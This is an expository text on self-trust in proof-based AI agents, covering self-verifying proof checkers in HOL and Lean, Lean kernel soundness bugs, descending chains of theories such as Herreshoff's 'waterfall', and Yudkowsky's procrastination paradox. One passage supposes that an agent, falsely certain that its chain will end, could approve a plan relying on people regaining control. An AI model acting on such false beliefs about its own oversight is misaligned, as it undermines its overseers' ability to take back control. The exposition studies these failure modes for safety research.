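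Each use of the method requires the outer logic to assume more than the inner one. The method cannot handle statements about the large set that supplies the model, so a proof in inner HOL may not assume that this set exists. If the inner proof assumes an inaccessible cardinal of its own, the outer logic needs a second, larger one. In general, to trust proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals, the outer logic must assume n + 1. The number of cardinals falls by one at each level from the outer logic inward, as n does in the series T+n.

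Fallenstein and Kumar apply this to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If updates cannot change the part that checks and installs them, the designers need to verify that part only once. If updates can change it, each version has to trust proofs about what later versions will permit.

Their solution requires the same kind of proof for every update v:

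"for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then v and the versions it permits behave safely for t updates".

If three nested inaccessible cardinals exist, the initial system, reasoning from outside, can trust a proof that assumes two. The first update and its successors are therefore safe for two further updates, or three counting the first. The same argument works for every t, and the requirement never changes because t is a variable in it. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier proposed this idea, called model polymorphism, for agents. It assumes that for every t there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still stronger assumption, is enough to provide a model in which this holds.

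Milawa allows self-replacement on a stricter condition. It accepts a new checker only with a proof that every sentence the new checker accepts was already provable under the old rules. A successor can therefore find proofs faster but cannot prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could relax this condition to require only a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

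### The reviews of 2016

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of this work while deciding on a grant to MIRI. In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer calls the software the first demonstration, to the reviewer's knowledge, of an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose mechanised logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

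The same reviewer found that Fallenstein and Kumar had not verified an actual self-updating program and did not appear to have built a checker that could run inside HOL and inspect the proofs that came with an update. The operating system had therefore been worked out as an argument but not implemented. Soares (2016) agreed with this assessment in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but it was going slowly because HOL needed further development.

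Two internal reviewers doubted that the problem would matter for practical AI. Both expected future systems to rely on heuristics or learned judgement more than on proofs, and one thought that a probabilistic reasoner could trust itself on the same kinds of evidence people use. Soares largely accepted this forecast, but answered that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method will probably work badly too, so designers need to know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. He also said that MIRI wanted to encourage tools for verifying self-modifying systems and did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

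One internal reviewer suggested an easier remedy, a finite chain like the series T+n. Soares replied that this would help "in a sense" but would not address the underlying gap in theories of reasoning. He did not claim that a finite chain would be too short in practice, so the reviewer's remedy is hard to object to for someone who only wants a long sequence of software updates. The case for doing more depends on whether proof-based agents are a useful guide to other reasoners.

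### Verifying Lean's checker in Lean

Mathematicians and software engineers increasingly use the proof assistant Lean, whose logic is a type theory with more elaborate rules than HOL's. Mario Carneiro proved an earlier version of Lean consistent, assuming standard set theory and, for every finite n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals. Lean 4 added features that his proof does not cover.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean 4 written in Lean. It runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Verifying the checker requires a precise account of Lean's rules, and in working on this Carneiro found an error in his earlier proof that each expression has essentially only one type. The proof sorted derivations into levels and required that substituting one expression into another give the higher of their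 two levels. The levels actually add up, so the claim became a conjecture again. The consistency proof doesn't need this claim, but a proof that the checker's code is correct needs it in some form.

In the newer version of the paper, Carneiro reports proofs of correctness for parts of the kernel, and the work has exposed one bug that could have allowed false theorems to pass. The largest gap in the formal theory is that it does not yet specify exactly which rules inductive types add, although the checker handles these types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its elements, as 0 and "add one" build the natural numbers. According to the abstract of a January 2026 POPL talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody had yet formalised the proof that Lean's logic is sound.

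Lean4Lean has proved some code correct relative to Lean's rules, but it has not proved those rules consistent. The code proof can be finished without large sets. A consistency proof for all of Lean, written in Lean, would need an added assumption, as Harrison's proof for full HOL did.

Bugs found in 2026 show how much the code proof matters. On 22 July Lean (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, though only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later Lean fixed another bug, found by Kumar, in how it handled certain inductive types. This one also got past the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

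Kumar showed that a single false proof could get past both the official kernel and an older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, by exploiting an unrelated bug in each. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* records that Lean4Lean had the kernel's bug too, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. Carneiro had identified this part of the checker as the largest gap in the verification.

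A proof about the checker's logic would not rule out faults in the layers beneath it. Lean's developers also fixed a memory-management fault that someone could have developed into a proof of a contradiction on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Candle's theorem extends down to machine code to rule out faults of this kind.

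## An infinite chain with full trust: first contradictory, then consistent but false

A finite chain of agents, such as the one that starts at PA+3, ends when it reaches its weakest theory. For a chain to continue forever, each theory in it must be followed by a weaker one.

A loop would do this, for instance two agents that vouch for each other's theories. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules it out, even if the agents vouch only for consistency. Suppose R and S are consistent, R proves Con(S), and S proves Con(R). If S were inconsistent, R would prove that it is, because PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. R also proves Con(S), so R would be inconsistent too. This argument can be formalized in S, which proves Con(R), so S proves its own consistency, which is impossible. Longer loops fail in the same way. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*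 that Gödel's theorem leaves open the possibility of an endless sequence of theories, each proving the consistency of the next.

### The plain chain

In the simplest endless chain, T₀ is PA plus the soundness schema for T₁, T₁ is PA plus the soundness schema for T₂, and so on. In general, Tₙ has the axioms of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

"for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

The subscripts count generations of agents, so T₁ is the theory of the first agent's successor. They run in the opposite direction to the numbers in PA+1 and PA+2. Any other sound theory could replace PA as the base.

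The chain looks like what the designers want. Every agent can license the next one, because the difficult step in its argument is an axiom. No agent relies on the soundness of its own theory, and every agent has the same kind of axioms as its parent.

The definition is circular, however. The axioms of T₀ mention provability in T₁, which depends on the axioms of T₁, which mention provability in T₂, and so on, without ever reaching a theory that is already defined.

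A single program can still list all these axioms. Given n, it prints the axioms of PA, followed by sentences about what follows from the axioms it prints for n + 1. Gödel's diagonal lemma lets these sentences refer to the program that prints them. The program can write them down without determining what Tₙ₊₁ proves.

### Why the circular definition is definite

Two programs might both fit the description but list theories with different theorems. Circular descriptions often have this fault. For example, every number satisfies the equation x = x, so the equation does not define a particular number.

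Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a theorem that rules this out. Will Sawin proved it, with some contributions from Benja Fallenstein, at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. The theorem covers descriptions of a sequence of theories in which each theory's extra axioms may mention provability in any theory of the sequence. If PA proves that two sequences both fit the same description, then PA also proves that, for every n, their nth theories have the same theorems.

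For the plain chain, call the two sequences U and V, and let E be the sentence "for every n, Uₙ and Vₙ have the same theorems". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves E.
2. Every Uₙ includes PA, so every Uₙ proves E.
3. Since Uₙ proves E, it also proves that "Uₙ₊₁ proves φ(x)" and "Vₙ₊₁ proves φ(x)" are equivalent.
4. Exchanging these phrases turns the extra axioms of Uₙ into those of Vₙ. So Uₙ proves everything that Vₙ proves.
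5. The same argument with U and V exchanged shows that Vₙ proves everything that Uₙ proves. So E holds.

PA therefore proves "if PA proves E, then E". By Löb's theorem, PA proves E, and since PA is sound, E is true.

A definition by recursion normally needs a starting case, but here Löb's theorem takes its place. Conversely, Stiennon also derives Löb's theorem from uniqueness. Suppose a theory U proves "if U proves A, then A". Then U fits the description "the axioms of U, together with the sentence that if this theory proves A, then A". The theory U + A fits it too, since it proves A. By uniqueness, U and U + A have the same theorems, so U proves A.

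### A contradiction from shifting the chain by one

The plain chain is well-defined, but all its theories are inconsistent. Suppose there is a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀. It uses some axioms of PA and some axioms about T₁. If we raise every index in the proof by one, the axioms of PA stay the same because they have no indices. The axioms about T₁ become axioms about T₂, which belong to T₁. The last line is still 0 = 1, so the result is a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁.

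We can formalize this reasoning in T₀, so T₀ proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then T₁ is inconsistent". T₀ also proves Con(T₁), an instance of the soundness schema for T₁. So T₀ proves Con(T₀), and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

Raising the indices illustrates the problem well, but it treats "T₁ proves" as a label, when the phrase actually abbreviates a long arithmetical formula about a program. A proof might use details of that formula that relabelling does not preserve. Pakhomov and Walsh avoid this by shifting the whole sequence of theories without changing the contents of proofs. With PA as the base, their argument goes as follows.

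Let D be the sentence that some program lists a sequence of theories with these properties:

- (a) The first theory is consistent.
- (b) Every theory includes PA and proves the consistency of the next.
- (c) PA proves (b), as a single statement about the whole sequence.

Suppose D is true, and remove the first theory, T₀, from the sequence. The shortened sequence begins with T₁, and T₀ proves that it has properties (a), (b) and (c). T₀ proves (a) because, by (b), it proves Con(T₁). It proves (b) because it includes PA. It proves (c) because the existence of a particular proof in PA is a Σ1 sentence, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. So T₀ proves D. Since T₀ is consistent and includes PA, PA + D is consistent.

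This argument uses only PA and D, so PA + D proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + D is therefore inconsistent, so D is false.

The plain chain has properties (b) and (c), because PA proves from the definition that every Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). It must therefore lack property (a), so T₀ is inconsistent. The theorem, which Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had each found earlier, also rules out repairing the chain by requiring only that each theory prove the consistency of the next, as long as PA can still prove in a single statement that every theory does so.

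### A contradiction from uniqueness

The uniqueness theorem gives a shorter refutation, using the sequence in which every theory has the axiom 0 = 1. PA proves that each of these theories proves 0 = 1, so PA plus the soundness schema for any of them also proves 0 = 1. The sequence therefore fits the description of the plain chain, and by uniqueness the plain chain is inconsistent.

PA can prove all this, so the sequence of inconsistent theories is a solution. All solutions have the same theorems by uniqueness, so every theory in the plain chain is inconsistent.

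Stiennon adds a variant that may explain more. The diagonal lemma also provides a single theory U, consisting of PA plus the soundness schema for U itself. The sequence U, U, U, ... fits the description of the plain chain, whose indices only made it look as though each theory trusted a different one. The chain is equivalent to one theory that fully trusts itself, which is inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

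### Herreshoff's guard

Both refutations depend on what PA can prove about the whole chain at once. Herreshoff's repair makes each link depend on a condition that PA can check for any particular n but cannot prove for all n. The condition concerns ZF, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. Let ψ(n) be the formula

"n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF".

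In the repaired chain, Tₙ has the axioms of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

"if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

The condition ψ(n) is the *guard* of the axiom. Whether it holds for a particular n can be decided by a finite calculation that decodes n and checks the resulting text. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every such calculation shows that n encodes no such proof, and PA can reproduce the calculation. T₀ therefore proves ψ(0), removes the guard from its axioms, and obtains the whole soundness schema for T₁, so it fully trusts T₁. Every later theory fully trusts its successor in the same way.

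But PA cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)". This sentence is Con(ZF), and ZF proves everything that PA proves about the natural numbers, so if PA proved Con(ZF), ZF would prove its own consistency.

The guard blocks the shift because property (c) no longer holds. For each particular n, PA proves that Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁). To prove this for all n at once, PA would have to prove that no n encodes a contradiction in ZF, because the guard would fail at such an n and Tₙ would not trust Tₙ₊₁. The refutation from uniqueness fails for the same reason. If the guard failed at n, the description would make Tₙ equivalent to PA, so PA can no longer verify that a sequence of inconsistent theories fits the description.

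The guard has to be about a theory stronger than the base. Suppose it were "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA". PA proves each instance of this but not the general statement. That is not enough for the repair, because PA also proves "for every n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in PA", as in Weaver's example, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything. PA could therefore prove that every theory in the chain can remove its guard. All the links would again be provable at once, and the chain would be contradictory. With ZF in the guard this reasoning fails, because a contradiction in ZF would not make PA inconsistent.

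### A guard that fails at 3

A simpler guard shows how the repaired chain behaves when the guard does fail. Let ψ(n) be "n is less than 3".

| Theory | Guard | Extra axioms | Same theorems as |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | 0 < 3, true | soundness schema for T₁ | PA+3 |
| T₁ | 1 < 3, true | soundness schema for T₂ | PA+2 |
| T₂ | 2 < 3, true | soundness schema for T₃ | PA+1 |
| T₃ | 3 < 3, false | none that matter | PA |

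The extra axioms of T₃ begin with "if 3 is less than 3", so PA already proves them. T₃ therefore has the same theorems as PA, and working out the other theories from the bottom up gives the finite chain that starts at PA+3.

The same would happen with the real guard if ZF were inconsistent. If N were the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in ZF, T_N would have the same theorems as PA, and T₀ would have the same theorems as PA+N. If ZF is consistent, no such N exists and the chain never reaches a bottom.

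### Why the guarded chain is consistent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prove that the chain is consistent by following a supposed falsehood from each theory to the next. This proof is needed because blocking two refutations does not exclude others. They reason in an auxiliary theory, which is PA with an added predicate "true" for the sentences of arithmetic. Tarski's theorem does not prevent this, because the predicate is a new symbol with its own axioms and not a formula of arithmetic. The auxiliary theory proves that all the axioms of PA are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth.

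The proof in the auxiliary theory has these steps:

1. Suppose that T₀ proves 0 = 1.
2. Since 0 = 1 is false, at least one axiom in the proof is false.
3. The axioms of PA are true, so the false axiom is a guarded one, "if ψ(0), then for every x, if T₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)".
4. This sentence can be false only if ψ(0) holds and, for some x, T₁ proves φ(x) although φ(x) is false.
5. So T₁ proves a false sentence. The reasoning of steps 2 to 4 now applies to T₁ and shows that ψ(1) holds and that T₂ proves a false sentence.
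6. By induction, ψ(n) holds for every n. So ZF is consistent.

The auxiliary theory thus proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose T₀ is inconsistent. Its proof of 0 = 1 is finite, so the auxiliary theory can check it and then prove Con(ZF). But ZF can define truth for the sentences of arithmetic, and it proves every arithmetical sentence that the auxiliary theory proves. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and so would be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZF is.

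T₀ proves Con(T₁), which is a Π1 sentence, and a consistent theory never proves a false Π1 sentence. So T₁ is consistent, and repeating the argument shows that T₂ and every later theory are consistent too.

### Every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent

The repaired chain avoids contradiction by including a false belief. To see this, add Con(ZF) to every theory, and let Uₙ be Tₙ + Con(ZF). Con(ZF) implies that every guard holds, so Uₙ proves every instance of the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. One instance is

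"if Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent".

Since Uₙ also has the axiom Con(ZF), it proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove that ZF is inconsistent. Uₙ therefore proves that adding Con(ZF) to Tₙ₊₁ gives a consistent theory. That theory is Uₙ₊₁, so Uₙ proves Con(Uₙ₊₁).

None of this depended on checking a guard for a particular n, so PA can prove it for all n at once. By the theorem that Pakhomov and Walsh prove, U₀ is inconsistent. T₀ therefore refutes Con(ZF). The same argument works from any other point in the chain, so every Tₙ refutes Con(ZF).

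Every theory in the chain proves "ZF is inconsistent", a Σ1 sentence that is false if ZF is consistent. So although all the theories are consistent, none of them is sound. Each theory's trust in the next is also mistaken. For example, T₀ proves that if T₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent. This implication is false, because T₁ does prove that ZF is inconsistent, but ZF is consistent.

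Suppose a machine takes a customer's deposit and returns it when a search through all the proofs in ZF finds a contradiction. The agent at T₀ can prove that every customer will get the money back, so it may open this machine to the public, but no customer will ever get the money back. The same agent remains reliable for Π1 goals, such as keeping a dam standing, because its theory is consistent.

Changing the guard would not remove the falsehood, since every computable chain with full trust contains false theories. Some infinite descents that are not computable do consist of true theories. Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, extends the language of arithmetic with symbols for provability in each theory of a family. He proves that some orderings with infinite descents have true theories along them, each with axioms for the truth of every theory below it. The proof is indirect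 and does not produce such an ordering. The result is little use for building agents, because no program could list an endless line of successors along one of these descents.

### What an agent believes about its successors

The false belief about set theory also gives the agent a false belief about its successors. T₀ proves that the guard fails somewhere, so it proves that there is a smallest N that encodes a contradiction in ZF. By the same reasoning as in the example where the guard fails at 3, T₀ proves that T_N has the same theorems as PA and that T₀ itself has the same theorems as PA+N. An agent that reasons in T₀ therefore believes that it is at the top of a finite chain and that generation N will be unable to license the next one.

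The agent can never say when this will happen. For any given number, it can check the guards up to that number and prove that N is larger. It can prove, for instance, that the first million generations can all license their successors. In every model of T₀, N is a nonstandard element that comes after all the ordinary numbers. The agent's successor has the same belief about the generations after it, and all of them are wrong because the line never ends.

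This error could affect what the agent does. Suppose the designers arrange for people to take back control as soon as some generation cannot license a successor from the chain. The agent at T₀ can prove that this will happen, and could approve a plan that depends on it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff defend the construction as a technical success. It shows that each agent in an endless line can fully trust the next without any agent falling below a fixed minimum strength. But they do not propose it as a way for a real agent to reason, since such an agent would be convinced that ZF is inconsistent. Their defence is sound, because Löb's theorem does not by itself force a line of agents to end, even if every agent in it demands full trust. But the guarded chain gives its designers no reason to share that trust, because they know that its theories are false.

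### Visser's sequence of 1988

Albert Visser built such a chain in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988), 25 years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. He wanted an example of provability statements that have no foundation. In an ascending series such as PA+1, PA+2 and so on, each theory reflects on an earlier one. Visser writes that a descending series rests "on presumption", and he calls its theories "thoroughly ungrounded". Whoever asserts T₀ claims to know that T₁ is reliable, whoever asserts T₁ claims the same of T₂, and no theory in the series justifies the rest.

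Łełyk and Walsh restate Visser's construction with a slightly different proof. Their base theory is a fragment of PA with much less induction, rather than PA itself. The program that lists the axioms of Tₙ first checks whether any number from 0 to n encodes a contradiction in ZF. If none does, the program lists the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. Otherwise, it lists only the base theory.

Herreshoff's guard is part of the axiom, whereas Visser's check is part of the program that lists the axioms. This makes no difference to the theorems, because PA can prove or refute ψ(n) for any particular n. Unlike Visser's check, Herreshoff's guard tests only n and not the smaller numbers. If ZF were inconsistent, the theories just after T_N could therefore become stronger than PA again, while in Visser's version they would all be equivalent to the base. T₀ is the same in both versions, since it depends only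 on the theories up to the first failure.

The consistency proof in Łełyk and Walsh works in ZF. Suppose that ZF is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. Then the chain has a bottom, and T₀ is the base theory plus finitely many rounds of the soundness schema. ZF proves that every such theory is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

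Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derive the same sentence, and the rest of their proof is also the same. Their derivation follows a falsehood along the chain from T₀ and needs only PA with a truth predicate. Visser's builds the chain upward from the place where it would stop. It uses much more of ZF, but it is shorter, and it makes clear that the theories are consistent because they describe a finite chain whose length is not an actual natural number.

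Herreshoff's chain is nicknamed the "waterfall", and the forum post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* applies the same guard to languages. By Tarski's theorem, a truth predicate for a language has to belong to a richer language, and logicians usually add such predicates from the bottom up. The post reverses this order. Its predicate true₀ applies to sentences that contain only true₁, true₂ and so on, true₁ applies to sentences that contain only true₂ and later predicates, and the series has no end. A reply to the post adapts a consistency proof by Jacob Hilton that closely resembles Visser's, and recommends checking all the numbers up to n, as Visser's program does. The reply leaves open how to state precisely the restriction on subscripts when sentences can quantify over them.

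Here too, the guard keeps the theory consistent but does not make it true. The post shows this with Stephen Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are false. If the tenth sentence is true, then the eleventh and all later sentences are false. But the eleventh states only that the sentences after it are false, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. The theory therefore refutes the tenth sentence, and it can refute every other sentence on the list in the same way. The sentences cannot all be false, though, because each would then be true in stating that the later ones are false. So the theory proves statements that cannot all be true.

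### Strength along the chain

Agents in the guarded chain keep much more proving power than agents in a finite one, because every Tₙ includes PA+k for every finite k. Each theory in the chain fully trusts a successor that includes PA, so each theory includes PA+1. Each theory therefore fully trusts a successor that includes PA+1, so each includes PA+2, and so on. So an agent in any generation can prove Goodstein's theorem and open the deposit machine that depends on it.

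The theories still get weaker. T₀ proves everything T₁ proves, and also Con(T₁), which T₁ cannot prove. But all the theories in the chain have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, whereas in the finite chain from PA+3 the ordinal falls at every step. This seems to show that the agents lose nothing important from one generation to the next.

The equality has a less encouraging explanation. Any computable ordering of the natural numbers can be described as restricted to the numbers smaller than every code of a contradiction in ZF. No such code exists, so the restriction removes nothing. But every Tₙ proves that one exists, and so proves that the restricted ordering is finite and has no infinite descent. Every Tₙ proves this even when the ordering does have an infinite descent.

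Pakhomov and Walsh set the proof-theoretic ordinal to ∞ for any theory that is wrong about an ordering in this way. Every theory in the guarded chain has this value. So does PA with the single added axiom "ZF is inconsistent", although that theory is too weak to license any of the successors in the chain.

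## The button that no successor presses

No change of guard could make the theories in Herreshoff's chain true, because of a theorem that applies to every computable chain with full trust. The theorem grew out of a story about a button.

In December 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky's technical note *The procrastination paradox* described an endless line of agents and a button. The agents share the goal that some agent presses the button, no matter which one or when. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

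If each agent fully trusts the theory of the next, no agent ever presses the button, even though each passes the job on only after proving that a later agent will do it. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have proved that a still later agent will. Since the first agent trusts whatever its successor proves, it concludes that a later agent will press the button in either case, and so leaves it alone. The second agent reasons the same way about the third, as does every agent after it.

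*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a single machine that can press the button now or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. The paper compares the machine to a person who always plans to do a piece of work later.

### From the story to a theorem

Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong turned the story into a theorem about theories. Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on be a computable chain in which every theory includes PA and fully trusts the next one. Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies a formula Press(n) for which PA proves

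"for every n, Press(n) if and only if Tₙ does not prove that for some m > n, Press(m)".

Write Later(n) for "for some m > n, Press(m)". Agent n then presses exactly when Tₙ does not prove Later(n). The following argument takes place inside Tₙ:

1. Either Press(n+1) holds or it does not.
2. If it holds, then Later(n) holds, because n + 1 comes after n.
3. If it does not hold, then Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1), by the definition of Press.
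4. In that case Later(n+1) is true, by the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. So some agent after n + 1 presses. That agent also comes after n, so Later(n) holds.
5. So Later(n) holds in both cases.

Tₙ therefore proves Later(n), and by the definition of Press, agent n does not press. The argument works for every n, so no agent presses. But then Later(n) is false for every n, so every theory in the chain has proved a false sentence. The error comes from the trust used in step 4, because Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1), which is false.

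PA can check each of these proofs once someone writes it down. T₀ therefore proves that agent 1 does not press, that agent 2 does not press, and likewise for any other specific agent. It also proves that some agent after the first one presses. These theorems need not contradict each other, because in a model of T₀ the number of the agent who presses can be nonstandard.

### What the proof assumes

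The theorem has four assumptions:

- Every theory includes PA, so that it can follow the definition of Press and the reasoning by cases.
- One program lists the axioms of Tₙ when given n.
- Every theory fully trusts the next. The proof uses this trust only for the formula Later, which is Σ2, so a weaker form of trust can already cause the trouble.
- The chain has no last theory.

Because the sequence is computable, "Tₙ proves" can be written as a formula of arithmetic in which n is a variable, as the diagonal lemma requires. Computability also ensures that Tₙ trusts the same theory that the definition of Press mentions. Łełyk and Walsh point out that if a program lists the sequence, theories that prove every true Σ1 sentence can correctly identify its nth member. Such theories can fail to identify the members of more complicated sequences, and then it matters how a theory describes its successor.

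The button argument does not require the theories to be consistent, and they may have any further axioms. It also does not require PA to prove, in a single statement, that every theory trusts the next. The refutations of the plain chain needed such a statement, so a guard could block them. The button argument uses one link at a time, and a guard that lets every agent trust its successor keeps every link, so it does not block the argument.

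Without the last assumption, an agent does press the button. In the finite chain from PA+3 down to PA, the fourth agent has no successors, so the statement "a later agent presses" is false for it. PA is sound and therefore does not prove this statement, so the fourth agent presses the button. The first three agents correctly leave it alone.

Dropping the trust also gets the button pressed. Suppose all the agents in an endless line reason in PA. To prove that a later agent presses, PA would have to prove that there is some sentence it does not prove. That amounts to proving Con(PA), which PA cannot do. So no agent finds such a proof, and every agent presses, starting with the first.

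Fallenstein and Soares find the same with an agent that reasons in ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. The agent takes a proposed action only if it has a proof that the action is at least as good as a default, which here is to press the button. It can't justify waiting, because it can't establish the necessary trust in its successor within ZFC, so it presses. The Löbian obstacle stops the agent from delegating at all, and therefore from putting off the press forever. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that this is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

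### Agents that stop searching

No program can follow the agents' rule exactly, because a program can find a proof if there is one but has no general way to establish that there is none. A real agent would search up to some limit and press the button if it had found no proof, and the theorem does not directly cover this case.

Suppose a simple formula sets a limit on proof length for each agent, and let Press(n) now mean that Tₙ has no proof of Later(n) within the limit for agent n. The reasoning by cases still works, because a proof within the limit is still a proof. So each Tₙ proves Later(n). If every agent's limit is at least the length of its shortest such proof, nobody presses, and the theories are wrong as before.

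The outcome changes if all the agents share one fixed limit. The sentence Later(n) contains the number n, so it gets longer as n gains digits. With a limit of a million symbols, an agent whose number has more than a million digits can't write Later(n) down, so it can't prove the sentence and will press. The theories' claim that a later agent presses is then true, but the press may not come for about 10^1,000,000 generations.

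### Yablo's paradox with proofs in place of truth

The definition of Press closely resembles Yablo's paradox, the endless list of sentences each stating that all the later ones are false. Replacing "Tₙ does not prove" with "it is not true" turns the definition into "agent n presses if and only if no later agent presses". Reading "agent n presses" as "sentence n is true" then gives Yablo's list.

No pattern of presses fits this new definition, just as no assignment of true and false fits Yablo's list. So an endless line of agents with perfect foresight could not follow the rule. Agents that rely on proofs can follow it without anyone pressing the button, because every theory proves the false statement that somebody will.

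The false theorems about the button come from each theory's trust in the next, since the use of provability alone is not enough to produce them. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) examines similar lists of sentences with a single theory. In one list, each sentence states that no later sentence is provable. A consistent theory proves none of these sentences, and a 1-consistent theory refutes none of them. In another list, each sentence states that all the later ones are provable. By a general form of Löb's theorem, the theory proves every sentence on this list, so they are all true.

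*Waterfall Truth Predicates* uses Yablo's list to test descending truth predicates, which also pass on trust in this way. Without a guard, each theory can use its truth predicate to prove that the next theory's axioms are true and that logic preserves truth. The theories would then form the plain chain, which is contradictory. With the guard, a theory can apply each truth predicate in any particular case but cannot prove that all of them work.

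The same split between a general statement and its instances appears in work on Yablo's paradox. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* describes Jeffrey Ketland's results about arithmetic with an added truth predicate. They concern the principle that, for every n, the nth Yablo sentence is true if and only if what it states is the case. Adding this principle as a single general statement leads to a contradiction. Adding only its separate instances, for sentence 1, sentence 2 and so on, gives a consistent theory, although one with only nonstandard models. The plain chain and the guarded chain differ in much the same way.

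Saul Kripke asked in 1975 whether an endless descending chain of languages, each with a truth predicate for the next, could contain sentences whose truth never traces back to anything outside the chain. According to the encyclopedia, Visser showed in 1989 that such chains produce paradoxes.

### Certainty without a press

The paradox does not depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that it affects, in almost the same form, a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Jessica Taylor gave a simpler version using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle. It avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question.

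Taylor's version has two programs for each agent. Aₙ outputs 1 if agent n presses the button. Bₙ is meant to output 1 if agent n or any later agent presses, so it outputs 1 if Aₙ or Bₙ₊₁ does. Bₙ uses the oracle to determine how likely this is, since running the programs for all the later agents might never end. Agent n must press if the probability that Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1 is less than 1. If that probability is 1, the agent may press or not.

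Every Bₙ therefore outputs 1 with certainty. Suppose B₅ output 1 with probability less than 1. B₅ outputs 1 whenever B₆ does, so the probability for B₆ would also be less than 1. Agent 5 would then have to press, and B₅ would output 1 with certainty, which contradicts the assumption. So every agent can be certain that someone after it will press, and is free not to press. If nobody presses, the only remaining condition is that Bₙ outputs 1 exactly as often as Bₙ₊₁ does. This holds when they all output 1, so the oracle can assign probability 1 to a press that never happens.

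Taylor's result is weaker than the theorem about chains, because it shows only that the agents may fail to press. They would also satisfy the rules if they all pressed. The problem is that nothing makes the value of Bₙ depend on an actual press.

Fallenstein and Soares's formal version of their story has the same gap. They define the value of waiting as the value of whatever the agent does at the next step. If the agent always waits, the value of waiting is defined as equal to itself, so any number satisfies the definition. In the theorem about chains, by contrast, Later(n) is a definite statement about numbers, and it is false.

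### Whether the infinite line is to blame

Some readers find the paradox hard to take seriously because no real line of machines goes on forever and many respectable methods of reasoning break down in infinite problems. Others see the fault as a missing base case, since each agent relies on the next to press the button and none ever does. Giving agents a rank that must fall with each generation would supply a base case, as in the finite chain from PA+3, but the line of agents would then have to end.

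The usual reply is that people see at once what to do, even in the infinite case. All the agents are in the same position, so if the first leaves the button alone, they all will. If a method of reasoning doesn't lead to this conclusion, it leaves out something people know, and its designers have less reason to rely on it in other cases.

This reply requires T₀ to prove the single statement "for every n, Tₙ proves Later(n)", which a person can see is true. In a consistent chain with full trust, T₀ cannot prove this statement. If it did, it could conclude that nobody presses the button, which contradicts its own theorem Later(0). In the plain chain, PA does prove the statement, which gives another proof that the plain chain is contradictory. In the guarded chain, T₀ stays consistent only because it cannot prove the statement.

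The infinite horizon is more plausibly the cause of a different puzzle with the same name. In that puzzle, the reward for pressing the button grows the longer an agent waits, so there is no best moment to press, because pressing one step later would always be better. In Yudkowsky's story the best choice is to press at once, and the agents still fail to do so.

### Discounting the future

Another diagnosis is that the goal is at fault. A press is worth 1 however late it comes, but the value drops suddenly to 0 if it never comes. Discounting removes this jump by making the value of a press shrink towards 0 the longer it is delayed. If a press loses half its value with each step of delay, it is worth 1 now, 1/2 at the next step and about 1/1,000 after ten steps. An agent that is sure of a later press can expect at most 1/2 from waiting, so it presses now.

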